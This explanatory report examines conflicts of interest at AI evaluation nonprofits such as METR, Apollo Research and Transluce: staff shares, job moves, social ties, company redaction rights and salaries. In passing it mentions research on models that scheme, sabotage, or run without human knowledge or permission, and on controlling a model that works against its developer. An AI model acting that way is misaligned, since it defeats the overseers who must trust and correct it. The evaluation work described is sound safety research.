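# Conflicts of Interest at AI Evaluation Nonprofits

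## What AI evaluation nonprofits do, and what counts as a conflict of interest

AI evaluation nonprofits are charitable organisations that test the most advanced AI models and review what the companies building them say about risk. They are one kind of third-party evaluator, which is any organisation outside an AI company that tests its models or examines its safety claims. The companies with the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier AI companies. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that outside safety testing depends on these companies' voluntary cooperation. Evaluators and companies also recruit from the same small research community, and some officials and executives doubt that people so closely connected can judge one another impartially.

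On November 5, 2026 METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published an estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on tasks with clear criteria for success. METR's researchers believed that much of the speed-up came from AI helping with the research. The Associated Press carried the story the same day. Its reporters, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, called METR an "independent monitoring group". They also told readers that METR lives on donations and takes no pay for its evaluations, but that AI companies give it access to their models and free tokens. (Tokens are the small units of text by which companies meter the use of a model, so free tokens amount to free use.)

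Those details matter because no outsider could check the estimate. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore had to rely on the judgment of the people who saw the data, so it is reasonable to ask who those people are and who pays them. METR's suggested citation for the report names only the organisation as author.

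Anthropic was also preparing what could be the largest stock offering ever, while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for the industry to slow down. It is hard to say which way a biased evaluator would have leaned, because a finding of faster progress would alarm people who fear losing control of AI but appeal to investors about to buy the company's shares.

### How an outside evaluation proceeds

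An evaluation starts with an access agreement, the contract that sets what the evaluator may see and what the company may keep from being published. The company may have a redaction right, which lets it remove information from the evaluator's report, or a publication veto, which lets it block the whole report.

An evaluator runs tests, reads documents, or does both. In its research, METR has mostly measured what AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer) can do, from suggesting small code edits to conducting AI research on their own. OpenAI has outsiders run independent evaluations in areas such as biosecurity and cybersecurity, and review the methods of its own evaluations. It also has outside subject experts try a model on real tasks from their field.

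Document review is closer to an inspection. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its own models, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted draft of an internal critique, sample data from earlier alignment tests, and the evidence Anthropic had used to conclude that Claude Opus 4 stayed below a company threshold for autonomy. METR also asked Anthropic to fill in a checklist confirming the assumptions most important to METR's assessment, though METR could not publish the answers. For the November 2026 report, METR had about eleven weeks of internal data and interviews with employees.

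The evaluator then writes a draft, and its own judgment matters most at this stage. METR's team had some internal disagreements over the acceleration estimate, as Chan and Huamani noted, but still had to decide what to tell the public.

The company then reads the draft. For a review that METR published in October 2026, Anthropic held a veto and the right to redact. According to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), Anthropic redacted nothing, and its comments led METR to make minor changes but not to alter any conclusions. Two weeks later, Anthropic heavily redacted the acceleration report, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR kept the right to tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended on the redacted material.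 After publication, newspaper stories and policy arguments cite the result.

In a newer arrangement, embedded evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. Anthropic also said that, to be independent, evaluators should hold no equity (shares, or rights to shares) in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. The operational condition is hard for an embedded team to meet, since the team can do very little without the company's systems and goodwill.

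### The main organisations

METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano founded in 2021. Beth Barnes, who led the project, had left OpenAI in the summer of 2022 after three years. TIME reported that she felt a neutral outside organisation should be developing AI evaluations, and she also described herself as one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees. Her team tested early versions of GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in March 2023. The project left ARC at the end of that year and took the name METR.

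Some readers took this early work for an audit. METR later said that it had never intended to claim to have audited anything, and that its work on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude consisted of informal pilots and research collaborations. The evaluators had signed nondisclosure agreements and had no right to share their findings outside the companies. Nobody had formally promised that the findings would affect release decisions. ARC could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further for particular tasks) and never had the final version that OpenAI released.

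METR now publishes its assessments and has access to far more information, so that disclaimer describes its early work better than its present work. But "audit" is still too strong a word. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity while on METR's staff, argued that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Unlike a financial auditor, who compares a company's accounts with agreed rules, an AI evaluator must often decide what would count as good evidence, which leaves more room for an outside interest to affect the answer.

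METR is still a nonprofit. So is Transluce, which investigates AI incidents and builds software for examining how agents behave. Transluce's *Governance* page lists its status as 501(c)(3), the US tax category for charities. Transluce also founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluators that sets standards for the field.

Apollo Research tests whether models scheme (pursue hidden goals while appearing to cooperate). In January it announced that it was leaving the charity that had housed it and becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests (Apollo Research, 2026). It raised money from investors and set up a team to build products for monitoring AI agents. Apollo said it would give priority to customers at the frontier of developing or using such agents, so it may test models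 from companies it also hopes to sell to. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, is also a public benefit corporation with investors.

Epoch AI, FAR.AI, SecureBio and Redwood Research were all US nonprofits in 2025. Epoch AI tracks trends in AI and builds benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. FAR.AI does safety research and looks for ways around models' safeguards. SecureBio tests whether models could help someone make a biological weapon, and Anthropic uses it as an evaluator. Redwood Research studies how a company could keep using a model safely even if the model were working against it.

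An evaluator's legal form affects which ties to look for. A nonprofit has no shareholders but usually needs donors, while a company's founders and investors own a stake that gains value as customers sign up.

### What a conflict of interest is

A conflict of interest exists when a secondary interest, such as money or friendship, could influence a professional judgment, whether or not it does. Universities use much the same definition. MIT's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Research Policy* (2025) applies the term wherever money or another personal concern could distort a researcher's judgment in designing, conducting or reporting a study. An evaluator who inherits Anthropic shares has a conflict as soon as they inherit them, even if they are honest and have not yet written about the company.

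Pointing out a conflict of interest is therefore not an accusation of bias. Share ownership and past employment are matters of record, but bias is far harder to establish, because one would have to compare a person's report with the one they would have written without the tie. Institutions therefore act on the ties they can find out about. Berkeley Lab's *Conflict of Interest in Research* (2025) bars employees from a substantial role in certain research agreements with outside companies if they know that they or a near relative have a significant stake. The bar applies before anyone has made a judgment that could be biased. METR similarly commits to reducing conflicts where it can and disclosing the rest in its assessments. For the same reason, a critic cannot refute a report by pointing to a conflict, or assume that an evaluator with no ties is right.

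MIT's policy covers conflicts that are "real or perceived". A conflict is actual when the person holds the interest while doing the work, and only perceived when an outsider would reasonably suspect an interest that the person doesn't hold. Sometimes the difference depends on dates. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that a lead outside investigator of an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face is married to Christiano, ARC's founder, who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. If so, the board seat created no actual conflict during the investigation, though people who knew about the marriage and the seat but not the dates could reasonably suspect one.

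Conflicts can also be personal or organisational. A personal conflict belongs to an individual, who can sell or give away the shares that create it (divestment) or stay out of the work (recusal). An organisational conflict belongs to the whole organisation, so one employee's recusal does not remove it. Arbor Research's *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2025), from a US health research organisation, lists organisational conflicts separately from individual ones for this reason. Apollo Research has to deal with both kinds. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that anyone with a financial interest in an organisation stays out of Apollo's evaluation of it. But Apollo also generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a market fee, which gives it an interest in being hired again that recusal cannot remove. It tries to limit that interest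 by refusing fees that depend on the result and other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates.

A tie is direct when it connects the evaluator to the company it evaluates, as owning shares does, and indirect when it runs through a third party, such as a spouse who owns shares in the company or a donor who has invested in it. METR refuses donations made by frontier company employees or at their direction. This rule prevents one kind of indirect tie, but as worded it would not exclude a donor who only owns shares.

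Some threats to an evaluator's independence involve no conflict of interest. For example, a right to redact reports can stop an impartial evaluator from publishing its evidence. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) defines independent evaluation as work in which evaluators can use their own judgment and report their findings without undue influence from the developer or the infrastructure provider. It also says that evaluators must be able to run and repeat their tests and to keep working over time.

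Dependence becomes a conflict of interest when the evaluator has something to lose. Adan and colleagues, drawing on work by the researcher Meredith Whittaker, argue that people who rely on industry infrastructure face pressure to avoid findings that might jeopardize their future access, even if nobody censors them. In line with this, they classify a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control for the period it covers, but a provider's credits as only partly under its control.

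The table shows which way each common tie would push a judgment, if it had any effect. "Leniency" means judging a company or its models safer than the evidence warrants, and "alarm" means judging them more dangerous.

| Tie | Likely push | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in the evaluated company | Leniency | A damaging report could lower their value. Shares in a rival would push towards alarm. |
| Past job at the company | Either way | A former employee may feel loyalty or hold a grievance. |
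| Possible future job there | Leniency | Harsh findings may put off the employer. |
| Friendships | Either way | Friends may work at the company, or may fear what it is building. |
| Pay | Either way | A company that pays fees can hire someone else next time; a salary that relies on public concern about AI rewards alarm. |
| Donors | Either way | A donor may own shares in the company, or may give out of worry about AI. |
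| Free tokens and other company support | Leniency | The company can withdraw them. |
| Access to models and internal data | Leniency | The company decides whether to renew it. |

Critics of METR have drawn opposite conclusions from its staff's social ties. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre it shares with some company staff. Gyges takes this as a reason to expect too little scrutiny of Anthropic. Other critics, as Curi reported, object to evaluators' closeness to effective altruism, a movement in which many people regard advanced AI as a grave danger. That tie would push evaluators towards alarm. The two influences need not cancel out, because an evaluator with both kinds of ties might trust Anthropic's staff too readily and still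 overstate the danger of AI in general.

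## Shares, past jobs and personal ties among evaluators' staff

Private companies do not usually publish which current and former staff own their shares, and nonprofits seldom publish their employees' investments. Most of the public evidence about evaluators' personal stakes therefore comes from the evaluators themselves. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, has given an unusually full account of hers. Understanding it requires some knowledge of how employees come to own shares in a private company and why those shares can be hard to get rid of.

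### How private-company shares bind people who leave

AI companies pay many of their staff partly in equity, which can make up a large part of a researcher's total pay. The shares vest, meaning they become the employee's own in stages, commonly over four years. Suppose an engineer receives 4,000 shares that vest evenly over four years. If she leaves after three years, she normally loses the 1,000 unvested shares but keeps the other 3,000, even if she joins an evaluator the following week.

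Some employees receive options instead, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. Employees who leave may have only a few months to use their options, and may owe tax on the paper gain before they can sell the shares.

Shares in a listed company can be sold on any trading day, but shares in a private company have no open market, and the company's contracts usually forbid holders to sell them or give them away without its consent. From time to time the company arranges a sale, often called a tender offer, in which it or outside investors buy shares from staff at a set price. The company decides when to hold the sale, how much each person may sell and whether former employees may take part. Someone who leaves shortly after one sale may wait a year or more for the next, even if they want to sell sooner.

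Selling shares does not always end a person's stake in a company. One Anthropic employee, who had helped colleagues plan their charitable giving, wrote in an online discussion that many of the people eligible for earlier sales had probably used the proceeds to exercise options on more Anthropic shares, partly because the tax rules could let them give far more to charity later.

A stock market listing loosens these limits. Chan and Huamani reported that Anthropic was planning one for late November 2026. Existing shareholders usually can't sell until a lock-up period of several months after the listing has ended. A former employee who still owns the shares a year after a listing has probably decided to keep them.

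### Barnes's OpenAI shares and the agreement she signed

In September 2021, while still working at OpenAI, Barnes made a legally binding pledge to donate 80% of any equity she had in the company. She explained in a public forum comment that she did this because she could not sell the equity, as chances to sell came only intermittently. OpenAI also refused to let her donate it, give it to another employee or put it in a donor-advised fund (an account from which the donor later directs gifts to charities). She eventually sold all of it to reduce any real or perceived conflict with METR's work, and wrote that she would have done so sooner if she could.

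She said only that the sale took place "last year". But she also mentioned that OpenAI had recently emailed her about releasing her from part of her exit agreement, and OpenAI sent such notices to former staff in May 2024. Her comment therefore probably dates from mid-2024, and the sale from 2023.

If those dates are right, Barnes probably still owned OpenAI equity during at least part of her team's work on GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. The pledge would have cut her personal stake to a fifth of its size. OpenAI, the company she was evaluating, had blocked the quickest ways to end the conflict. This complicates Anthropic's condition that its evaluators hold none of its equity. A private company that wants its evaluators not to hold its shares can help by buying the shares back or letting former staff give them away.

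Besides her equity, Barnes had another tie to OpenAI through a general release she signed when she left. In it, she gave up legal claims against the company and, under a non-disparagement clause, promised not to speak ill of it. Read strictly, the clause would have let OpenAI sue her for true and reasonable criticism. Barnes recalled thinking this reading was too absurd to be what the clause meant, and lawyers later advised her that the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable.

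OpenAI offered by email to free Barnes from the non-disparagement clause and from a non-solicitation clause, which typically stops a departing employee from recruiting former colleagues. It did not cancel the rest of her agreement, though it had done so for some others. Barnes was unsure whether the email had any legal force, because the agreement allowed changes only in writing signed by both sides.

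As far as she could remember, fear of a financial penalty never affected her decisions, and she was fairly sure it had never occurred to her that OpenAI could take back her equity or stop her selling it. She thought that signing had probably still influenced her, because she wanted a reputation for keeping agreements so that AI companies would trust her with confidential information. That motive is stronger for evaluators than for most former employees, because much of their work depends on companies trusting them with secrets.

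Barnes wrote that many researchers and company employees, herself included, had felt unable to share their criticisms honestly outside a small circle. She listed confidentiality agreements first among the causes, since they forbid any criticism based on what a person saw inside the company. She then pointed to the companies' informal power. A company can become less willing to collaborate with a critic, enforce its confidentiality rules more strictly, make life harder for the critic's colleagues or even lie to its staff about the critic's conduct. Her last reason was that researchers generally want to be neutral experts rather than campaigners. She did not count shares or non-disparagement clauses among the main causes.

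Selling shares removes none of these pressures, and METR has since described how one of them affected its own work. In early 2026 it assessed whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) acknowledged that the need for strong working relationships had affected both the design of the exercise and smaller judgment calls. METR let companies withdraw without public notice and was fairly selective about which redactions it challenged. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. A careful researcher would often drop such claims anyway, but METR said that concern for its relationships with the companies was part of the reason. It stood by its conclusions.

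Barnes's remedies were mostly aimed at people still working at the companies. She wanted an end to non-disparagement clauses and clear protection for employees who report safety concerns, even if they have to reveal confidential information. She also liked a proposal, which she credited to Paul Christiano, to let employees anonymously add caveats to a company's most important safety promises and to show the public those caveats beside the promises.

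### What a critical finding could cost a shareholder

The influence of shares on a person's judgment depends partly on how much money the person could lose. If someone owns N vested shares at price P, and a critical finding cuts the price by a fraction d, the loss is N × P × d. Dividing that by the person's annual salary gives the loss in years of pay.

A hypothetical researcher left an AI company with 10,000 vested shares worth $300 each ($3 million in total) and now earns $200,000 a year at a nonprofit evaluator. She is deciding whether to report a serious flaw in the company's safeguards. The table shows what she would lose if the report lowered the share price, depending on what she had done with her shares.

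| What she has done with the shares | Loss if the price falls 2% | Loss if the price falls 10% | Fall that would cost a year's salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept them all | $60,000 | $300,000 | 6.7% |
| Pledged 80% to charity | $12,000 | $60,000 | 33% |
| Sold them all | $0 | $0 | None |

If she has kept all her shares, a 10% fall in their value costs her a year and a half of salary. Most safety reports will move a company's value far less than that, and she would know it. But even if she saw only a one-in-ten chance of a 10% fall, her expected loss would be $30,000, or 15% of her salary.

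A pledge like Barnes's greatly reduces the personal loss if the share price falls, but the charities still lose money. In the example, a 10% fall would take $240,000 from them, and a researcher who cares about those charities might find that as painful as losing the money herself. An employer's matching scheme can raise the sum further. The Anthropic employee quoted above described one in which the company adds three times the gift, on up to half of an early employee's equity. If the researcher had pledged half her shares under such a scheme, and the company paid its match in shares, $6 million for the charities would depend on the share price, twice the value of her original holding.

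The incentive is more complicated than the example suggests because it depends on both the timing and the finding. If the share price falls before a shareholder can sell, the loss is only on paper, and the price may recover before the next sale. Bad news is more threatening a few weeks before a tender offer or a listing. A report of unusually fast progress, however, might raise the price.

### The argument over whether safety staff should hold shares

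A researcher joining Anthropic to work on the character of its Claude models planned to accept equity, which set off a long online argument on this question. Most of the discussion was about company employees, and only some of the arguments apply to outside evaluators.

One critic thought that avoiding a large financial stake was among the most basic precautions for anyone whose work might show that a model was unsafe to train further or release. The critic worried that honest people would rationalise because the evidence in any particular case would be ambiguous, and did not expect anyone to sell out humanity knowingly. Methods for measuring AI risk are so poor, the critic argued, that it would rarely be obvious that lives were at stake or that a given action would help. The critic would also have liked safety staff to sell their other AI-related investments, but thought a stake in their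 own employer was more serious, because an employee can affect that company's value much more than the whole industry's.

An Anthropic employee who owned equity replied that it hardly affected their decisions. They could not recall ever thinking about the shares when arguing inside the company for measures that would cost it money. Another participant objected that this is weak evidence, because people are not aware of everything that influences them. The employee accepted that outsiders had good reason to doubt the claim. That concession seems right, since outsiders cannot inspect a person's motives and the person may not see them clearly either.

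The employee's stronger argument was that the shares had a comparatively small effect on his or her judgment. The employee had pledged half of them to charity and expected to give away most of the rest. Colleagues with much larger combined holdings planned to support similar causes, so Anthropic's success would matter to the employee's charitable goals even without the shares. The employee also thought that social surroundings distort judgment far more, and guessed that choosing to live in Berkeley or San Francisco had at least ten times the effect. Some people who replied granted that this might be true, but argued that if friends and colleagues already push a person's judgment one way, the person has more reason to remove the financial push and should also have a plan for the social one.

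The new recruit took the conflict seriously but decided to accept the equity, and might still give it up later. The money could go to good causes, and it would also buy security, freedom to change jobs and help for family. If safety staff in general refused equity, they would earn much less than colleagues who make the models more capable, because equity is such a large part of pay. Strong researchers who care about both safety and money might then choose capabilities work instead. A company could avoid this by paying its safety staff the same total in cash, or by paying nobody in equity. The recruit noted that even a cash salary gives an employee some reason not to make trouble.

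Paying staff in cash answers the recruitment objection well, but only an employer can do it. An employee acting alone has to either keep the conflict of interest or take a large pay cut.

The case for selling shares is stronger for staff at outside evaluators, because evaluators do not pay them in shares of the companies they test. Staff who sell their old shares lose none of their current pay, though they give up any later rise in the price, which could be considerable. A strict ban on owning shares might also prevent an evaluator from hiring some former employees of these companies, who know how the systems work but are also the people most likely to own shares they can't yet sell. The evaluator could hire them in the meantime if it recused them from evaluations of their former company, though this would keep them away from the systems they know best.

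The participants also disagreed about credibility. Inside a company, a shareholder who argues for a costly safety measure can point out that they would lose money along with everyone else in the room. Outsiders find it much harder to tell what is in a company's interest, and many already suspect that warnings about dangerous AI are a form of advertising. Evaluators write mainly for outsiders, so holding shares adds little to their credibility and leaves them more exposed to that suspicion.

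### Job moves and job talks

Evaluators' staff may have ties to a former employer other than equity. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI and joined METR, whose staff page lists him among its technical staff. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, pointed out that he is credited in the *Frontier Risk Report*, which assessed OpenAI among other companies. The report's conflict checklist did not include his recent job there. The checklist follows AEF-1, a December 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, and covers whether evaluators work for the company during the evaluation. Cunningham did not, so omitting his past job was consistent with the checklist.

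His credit was for evaluations and infrastructure, and the report covered four companies. To judge whether the move mattered, a reader would need to know how much of the OpenAI work he did and whether he left on good terms. A former employee can be one of a company's more outspoken critics, as Barnes has been. Former colleagues can also have different obligations to the company. Chris Painter, who works at METR, once did part-time contract work with Barnes at OpenAI, but Barnes was very confident that he had never been under a non-disparagement obligation to the company.

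Luke Hewitt had a closer connection to the model he evaluated. He consulted for OpenAI on the risk that AI could be used to persuade people, and OpenAI lists him as a contributor to the system card for GPT-4o, the document that describes the model and the tests OpenAI ran on it. According to Bak-Coleman, Hewitt's later work on how models behave included co-writing a Transluce report on mental health that evaluated GPT-4o. Besides any loyalty to OpenAI, he might have been reluctant to find fault with a model he had helped test. But his consulting concerned persuasion and the later report concerned mental health, so he was not simply evaluating his own work.

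A possible future job is a more worrying tie than a past one, because the company still has something to offer. Bak-Coleman reported, linking to METR's disclosures, that one evaluator on METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company. Anthropic had redacted most of METR's key evidence, so readers depended on the evaluators' judgment.

Someone who hopes to work at Anthropic has a reason not to annoy it, though it is unclear which finding the company would have preferred. The evaluator's role also matters, since an engineer who checked the data pipeline could do less to tilt the conclusions than someone who wrote them. METR did disclose the talks, which outsiders could hardly have discovered otherwise.

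An evaluator could avoid this conflict of interest by asking staff to tell their managers as soon as they begin job talks with an AI company, and by taking them off work on that company until the talks end. This would be awkward for a team in the middle of an eleven-week assessment, but much easier than proving afterwards that the talks hadn't affected the assessment.

### Friends, former colleagues and a shared building

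Gyges thought that METR understated the problem when it disclosed its staff's "strong social ties" to AI company employees and its place in a shared research centre, Constellation. Gyges argued that METR would probably have to withdraw from judging Anthropic under the standards for accountants. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict, and the history of the firm's managers would also matter because they control the accountant's career.

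The comparison is a fair standard, but METR's phrase "strong social ties" is too vague to show whether METR would fail it. The phrase could describe anything from old friends to married couples. A shared building is even weaker evidence. It makes friendships more likely and lets people talk informally, which may be how an evaluator first hears that something is wrong. But someone who publishes a harsh report may also run into the people it criticizes.

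These ties exist partly because the field has been small. In another online discussion, one person who read METR's staff list recognised about half the names from four to eight years around AI safety research, though fewer had held full-time technical jobs in it. Several safety researchers have moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, so an evaluator who once worked at OpenAI may have friends at Anthropic without having worked there. A rule that covered only past employers would not cover those friendships.

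Friendships are harder to deal with than shares, which staff can sell. An evaluator can keep a person away from work that involves their partner or former housemate, but a small organisation soon runs short of substitutes. METR had about 35 employees, according to the figure Gyges cited, and only some of them evaluate models. If much of the staff has friends at Anthropic, recusing all of them might leave nobody with the right skills. METR could still ask people outside this social circle to check its most important judgments, provided Anthropic let them see the evidence.

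### What staff have not disclosed

Some published evaluations give no information about personal ties. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) has a long appendix on how METR and Anthropic worked together, including their nondisclosure agreement and Anthropic's review of the text before publication, but the review contains no statement about staff shares, past jobs or friendships. According to a footnote, a few METR staff had, as individuals, commented informally on early drafts of the Anthropic report that METR later reviewed. People may find it harder to criticise an argument they have helped to improve, though METR still recorded several disagreements with Anthropic's reasoning.

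METR's staff page gives names and job titles but not shareholdings. Apollo Research does not name anyone its recusal rule has applied to, so readers cannot tell whether it has recused several people or none.

This lack of disclosure is not a sign that evaluators are hiding shares. Many have never worked for an AI company and may have nothing to declare. Others may have sold their shares, as Barnes did, without writing about it. METR's commitment to disclose covers conflicts that it has not mitigated, so its report need not mention a person it has already taken off an evaluation.

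Readers would learn much more from an explicit statement that nobody on a team owns shares in the company than from a blank space. Such a statement would take very little effort to write, but it would still depend on what staff had told their employer. Gyges suggested that METR hire an accounting firm to examine its conflicts of interest publicly. An outside firm could ask staff for records of share sales and current holdings, which would settle the financial question for those who agreed to provide them, though friendships would be much harder to check.

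## What evaluators' staff are paid

Outsiders can find out more about evaluators' pay than about their shares, because US charities have to publish some of what they pay. In August 2026 news sites reported that METR was offering pay of up to about half a million dollars a year. METR's job adverts confirm that figure as the top of a range. Nobody named in METR's most recent public tax return, which covers 2024, earned much more than half that amount.

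### What a Form 990 reveals about pay

US nonprofits report pay on Form 990, an annual return to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Most tax-exempt organisations must file one, according to *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, a page in ProPublica's database of these returns. Those with revenue under $200,000 and assets under $500,000 can file a shorter version. The full form names all directors and officers, even unpaid ones, as well as key employees and the five best-paid other staff who earn more than $100,000. Everyone else's pay appears only in a total, so most researchers at a large evaluator are not named.

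METR's return for 2024 lists twelve people. The best paid, a member of its technical staff, received about $184,000 from METR itself and $84,000 from a related organisation, probably ARC, METR's former parent. Other benefits bring the total to about $274,000. Barnes's total was about $255,000, the third highest, but the column for pay from METR itself shows only $173,000 of it.

Redwood Research paid a little more. In 2024 its chief scientist received about $323,000 and its chief executive about $283,000, including benefits, according to ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc*. In 2022 Redwood paid one technical employee $385,000 before benefits.

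Transluce's first return covers only May 29 to December 31, 2024. It lists a salary of $162,500 for the chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, according to Siviq, another site that republishes nonprofit filings. If Transluce paid him throughout that period, his annual rate was about $275,000. The chief scientist received about $184,000 for the same seven months, including a bonus of nearly $19,000.

These figures become public late. A charity's return for a calendar year is due the following May, and the charity can get six more months. The IRS received Redwood's returns for 2022 and 2023 each on November 15 of the following year, according to Cause IQ's *Program areas at Redwood Research Group*. In August 2026, METR's latest return on ProPublica's site was still the one for 2024. METR's 2026 staff pay may therefore not be public until late 2027 or after.

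A newer organisation's fundraising target can give a rough idea of pay. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that designs standards for AI audits, wanted $13 million to cover 14 staff and two years of operations, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). That is about $464,000 per person per year, but it has to cover all of AVERI's costs, not just pay. Pay made up roughly half of spending at METR and Transluce in 2024. If AVERI is similar, its average salary would be around $230,000.

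### Where the $500,000 figure came from

The figure comes from a Business Insider story about METR's difficulty in finding staff. The Chinese financial site 金融界 relayed the story on August 3 in *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), whose headline says that even $500,000 a year could not attract people. The article itself gives $503,000 only as the most that METR was offering for its open jobs.

That number matches the top of the range in METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, an advert for a job running tests on models and writing up the results. The range started at $286,000. METR's pay offers vary a great deal by job, as its adverts *Member of Technical Staff, Research* and *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics* and the job-site profile *METR — Unlimited PTO Jobs* show. The table gives the ranges METR advertised in 2026, to the nearest thousand dollars.

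| Job at METR | Advertised annual salary |
|---|---|
| IT systems engineer | $153,000–$215,000 |
| Researcher | $250,000–$450,000 |
| Evaluation execution | $286,000–$503,000 |
| Cyberforensics investigator | $402,000–$579,000 |
| Chief information security officer | $492,000–$578,000 |

The two highest pay ranges are for security specialists. The cyberforensics investigators would spend up to several weeks at a time inside AI companies, working out what went wrong in incidents such as complex cyberattacks by AI agents. METR needs people who have already led investigations of severe security incidents, and they can earn a lot elsewhere.

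The top of an advertised salary range is a poor guide to what people earn. In 2024 METR advertised up to $420,000 for research engineers, yet its return for that year names nobody who received more than $274,000. A few people may have had higher annual rates, because the return would show only a few months' pay for someone hired in the autumn. METR has probably raised pay since then, but the adverts alone can't show by how much.

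Besides salary, METR matches staff retirement contributions up to 8% of salary, which could add $24,000 for someone earning $300,000. The job-site profile also lists $15,000 a year for taxi rides and $7,500 for wellness.

### Pay at AI companies and public watchdogs

METR's *Careers* page advertises "Base salaries competitive with top AI labs", a comparison that leaves out shares. A general posting in METR's job feed (2026) describes its pay as competitive with Bay Area technology jobs "excluding equity". Chris Painter, now METR's president, told Business Insider that METR's pay was close to the companies' but came without shares.

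METR can match AI companies on salary and still pay far less in total, because the companies also give employees shares that can be worth much more than the salary. In late 2025 the Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's stock-based pay at an average of about $1.5 million per employee. An employee who received that much in stock and $500,000 in salary would lose three-quarters of their income by moving to METR on the same salary. A few very large awards can raise the average, so many employees would give up less. Shares in a private company are also harder to spend than cash.

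METR's lowest offer for the evaluation job is well above the most that a US federal agency can pay a senior scientist on the general civil service pay scale, which stops at about $200,000. Some agencies, particularly financial regulators, have authority to pay more than this scale allows.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the firms that audit US listed companies, has paid its leaders far more than METR has paid its own. Until 2025 the PCAOB's chair earned about $670,000 a year and its other board members about $550,000. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises the PCAOB, then cut both sums steeply for 2026. Because these figures are for board members rather than ordinary inspectors, the fairest comparison is with Barnes, who received about $255,000 in 2024. The PCAOB is also a nonprofit, but it is funded by compulsory fees from listed companies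 and brokers, so it does not have to justify its salaries to donors.

### Arguments over high pay

An evaluator on a low salary has a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies, since a job at one of them could multiply their income. Better pay weakens that reason but doesn't remove it, because a company job would still come with shares. METR's salaries were already close to the companies' when one of the evaluators on its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job at Anthropic.

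Higher pay could also help evaluators recruit the many more staff they need. A bill before the Massachusetts legislature would require outside auditors to check AI companies' compliance every year and to evaluate their models for catastrophic risks about every four months. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, reported that too few people have the right skills to do this. Barnes told Business Insider that she would like METR to be several times larger and that it could raise the money but could not find enough qualified people. If METR struggles to hire at up to $503,000, paying still more might mostly draw staff from other evaluators. Painter thought clear regulation would help, because more company employees might then be willing to join.

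Pay affects who applies as well as how many. People who accept a large pay cut to work at a nonprofit often believe strongly in its cause, which in this field tends to mean they already think advanced AI is very dangerous. Others can afford the cut because they have made money from shares in an AI company. A market salary lets an evaluator hire a security engineer who has neither a fortune nor strong views about AI, which could make its staff's sympathies more varied.

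But higher salaries make the loss of a major donor harder to withstand, which gives managers and staff more reason to avoid findings that such a donor would dislike. If METR's staff of about 35 earned an average of $300,000, their salaries alone would come to $10.5 million a year, more than METR's total spending in 2024. Donations made up 99.7% of METR's income that year. Savings give some protection. Redwood spent $2.9 million in 2024 despite receiving less than $10,000 in donations, and METR ended the year with net assets worth about eight months of its spending.

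Critics could also say that evaluators profit from alarm, because frightening reports bring in donations and donations pay salaries. The incentive is real, but a high salary makes it look larger than it is. If concern about AI faded, an evaluator would lose the difference between their present pay and what they could earn elsewhere. A security engineer paid $500,000 who could earn the same at a bank would lose little, while a policy researcher paid $200,000 whose next-best job pays $110,000 would lose $90,000 a year.

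Not all of METR's results suggest cause for alarm. METR noted in a job advert that it is known both for finding that AI agents can handle ever longer tasks and for one of the most negative results on AI's usefulness. The negative result came from a randomised trial in which experienced software developers overestimated how much AI tools helped them. An organisation that cared only about raising alarm would have had little reason to publish that trial. But METR chose these examples itself, in an advert meant to attract staff, and readers can't tell from them how it handles less prominent results.

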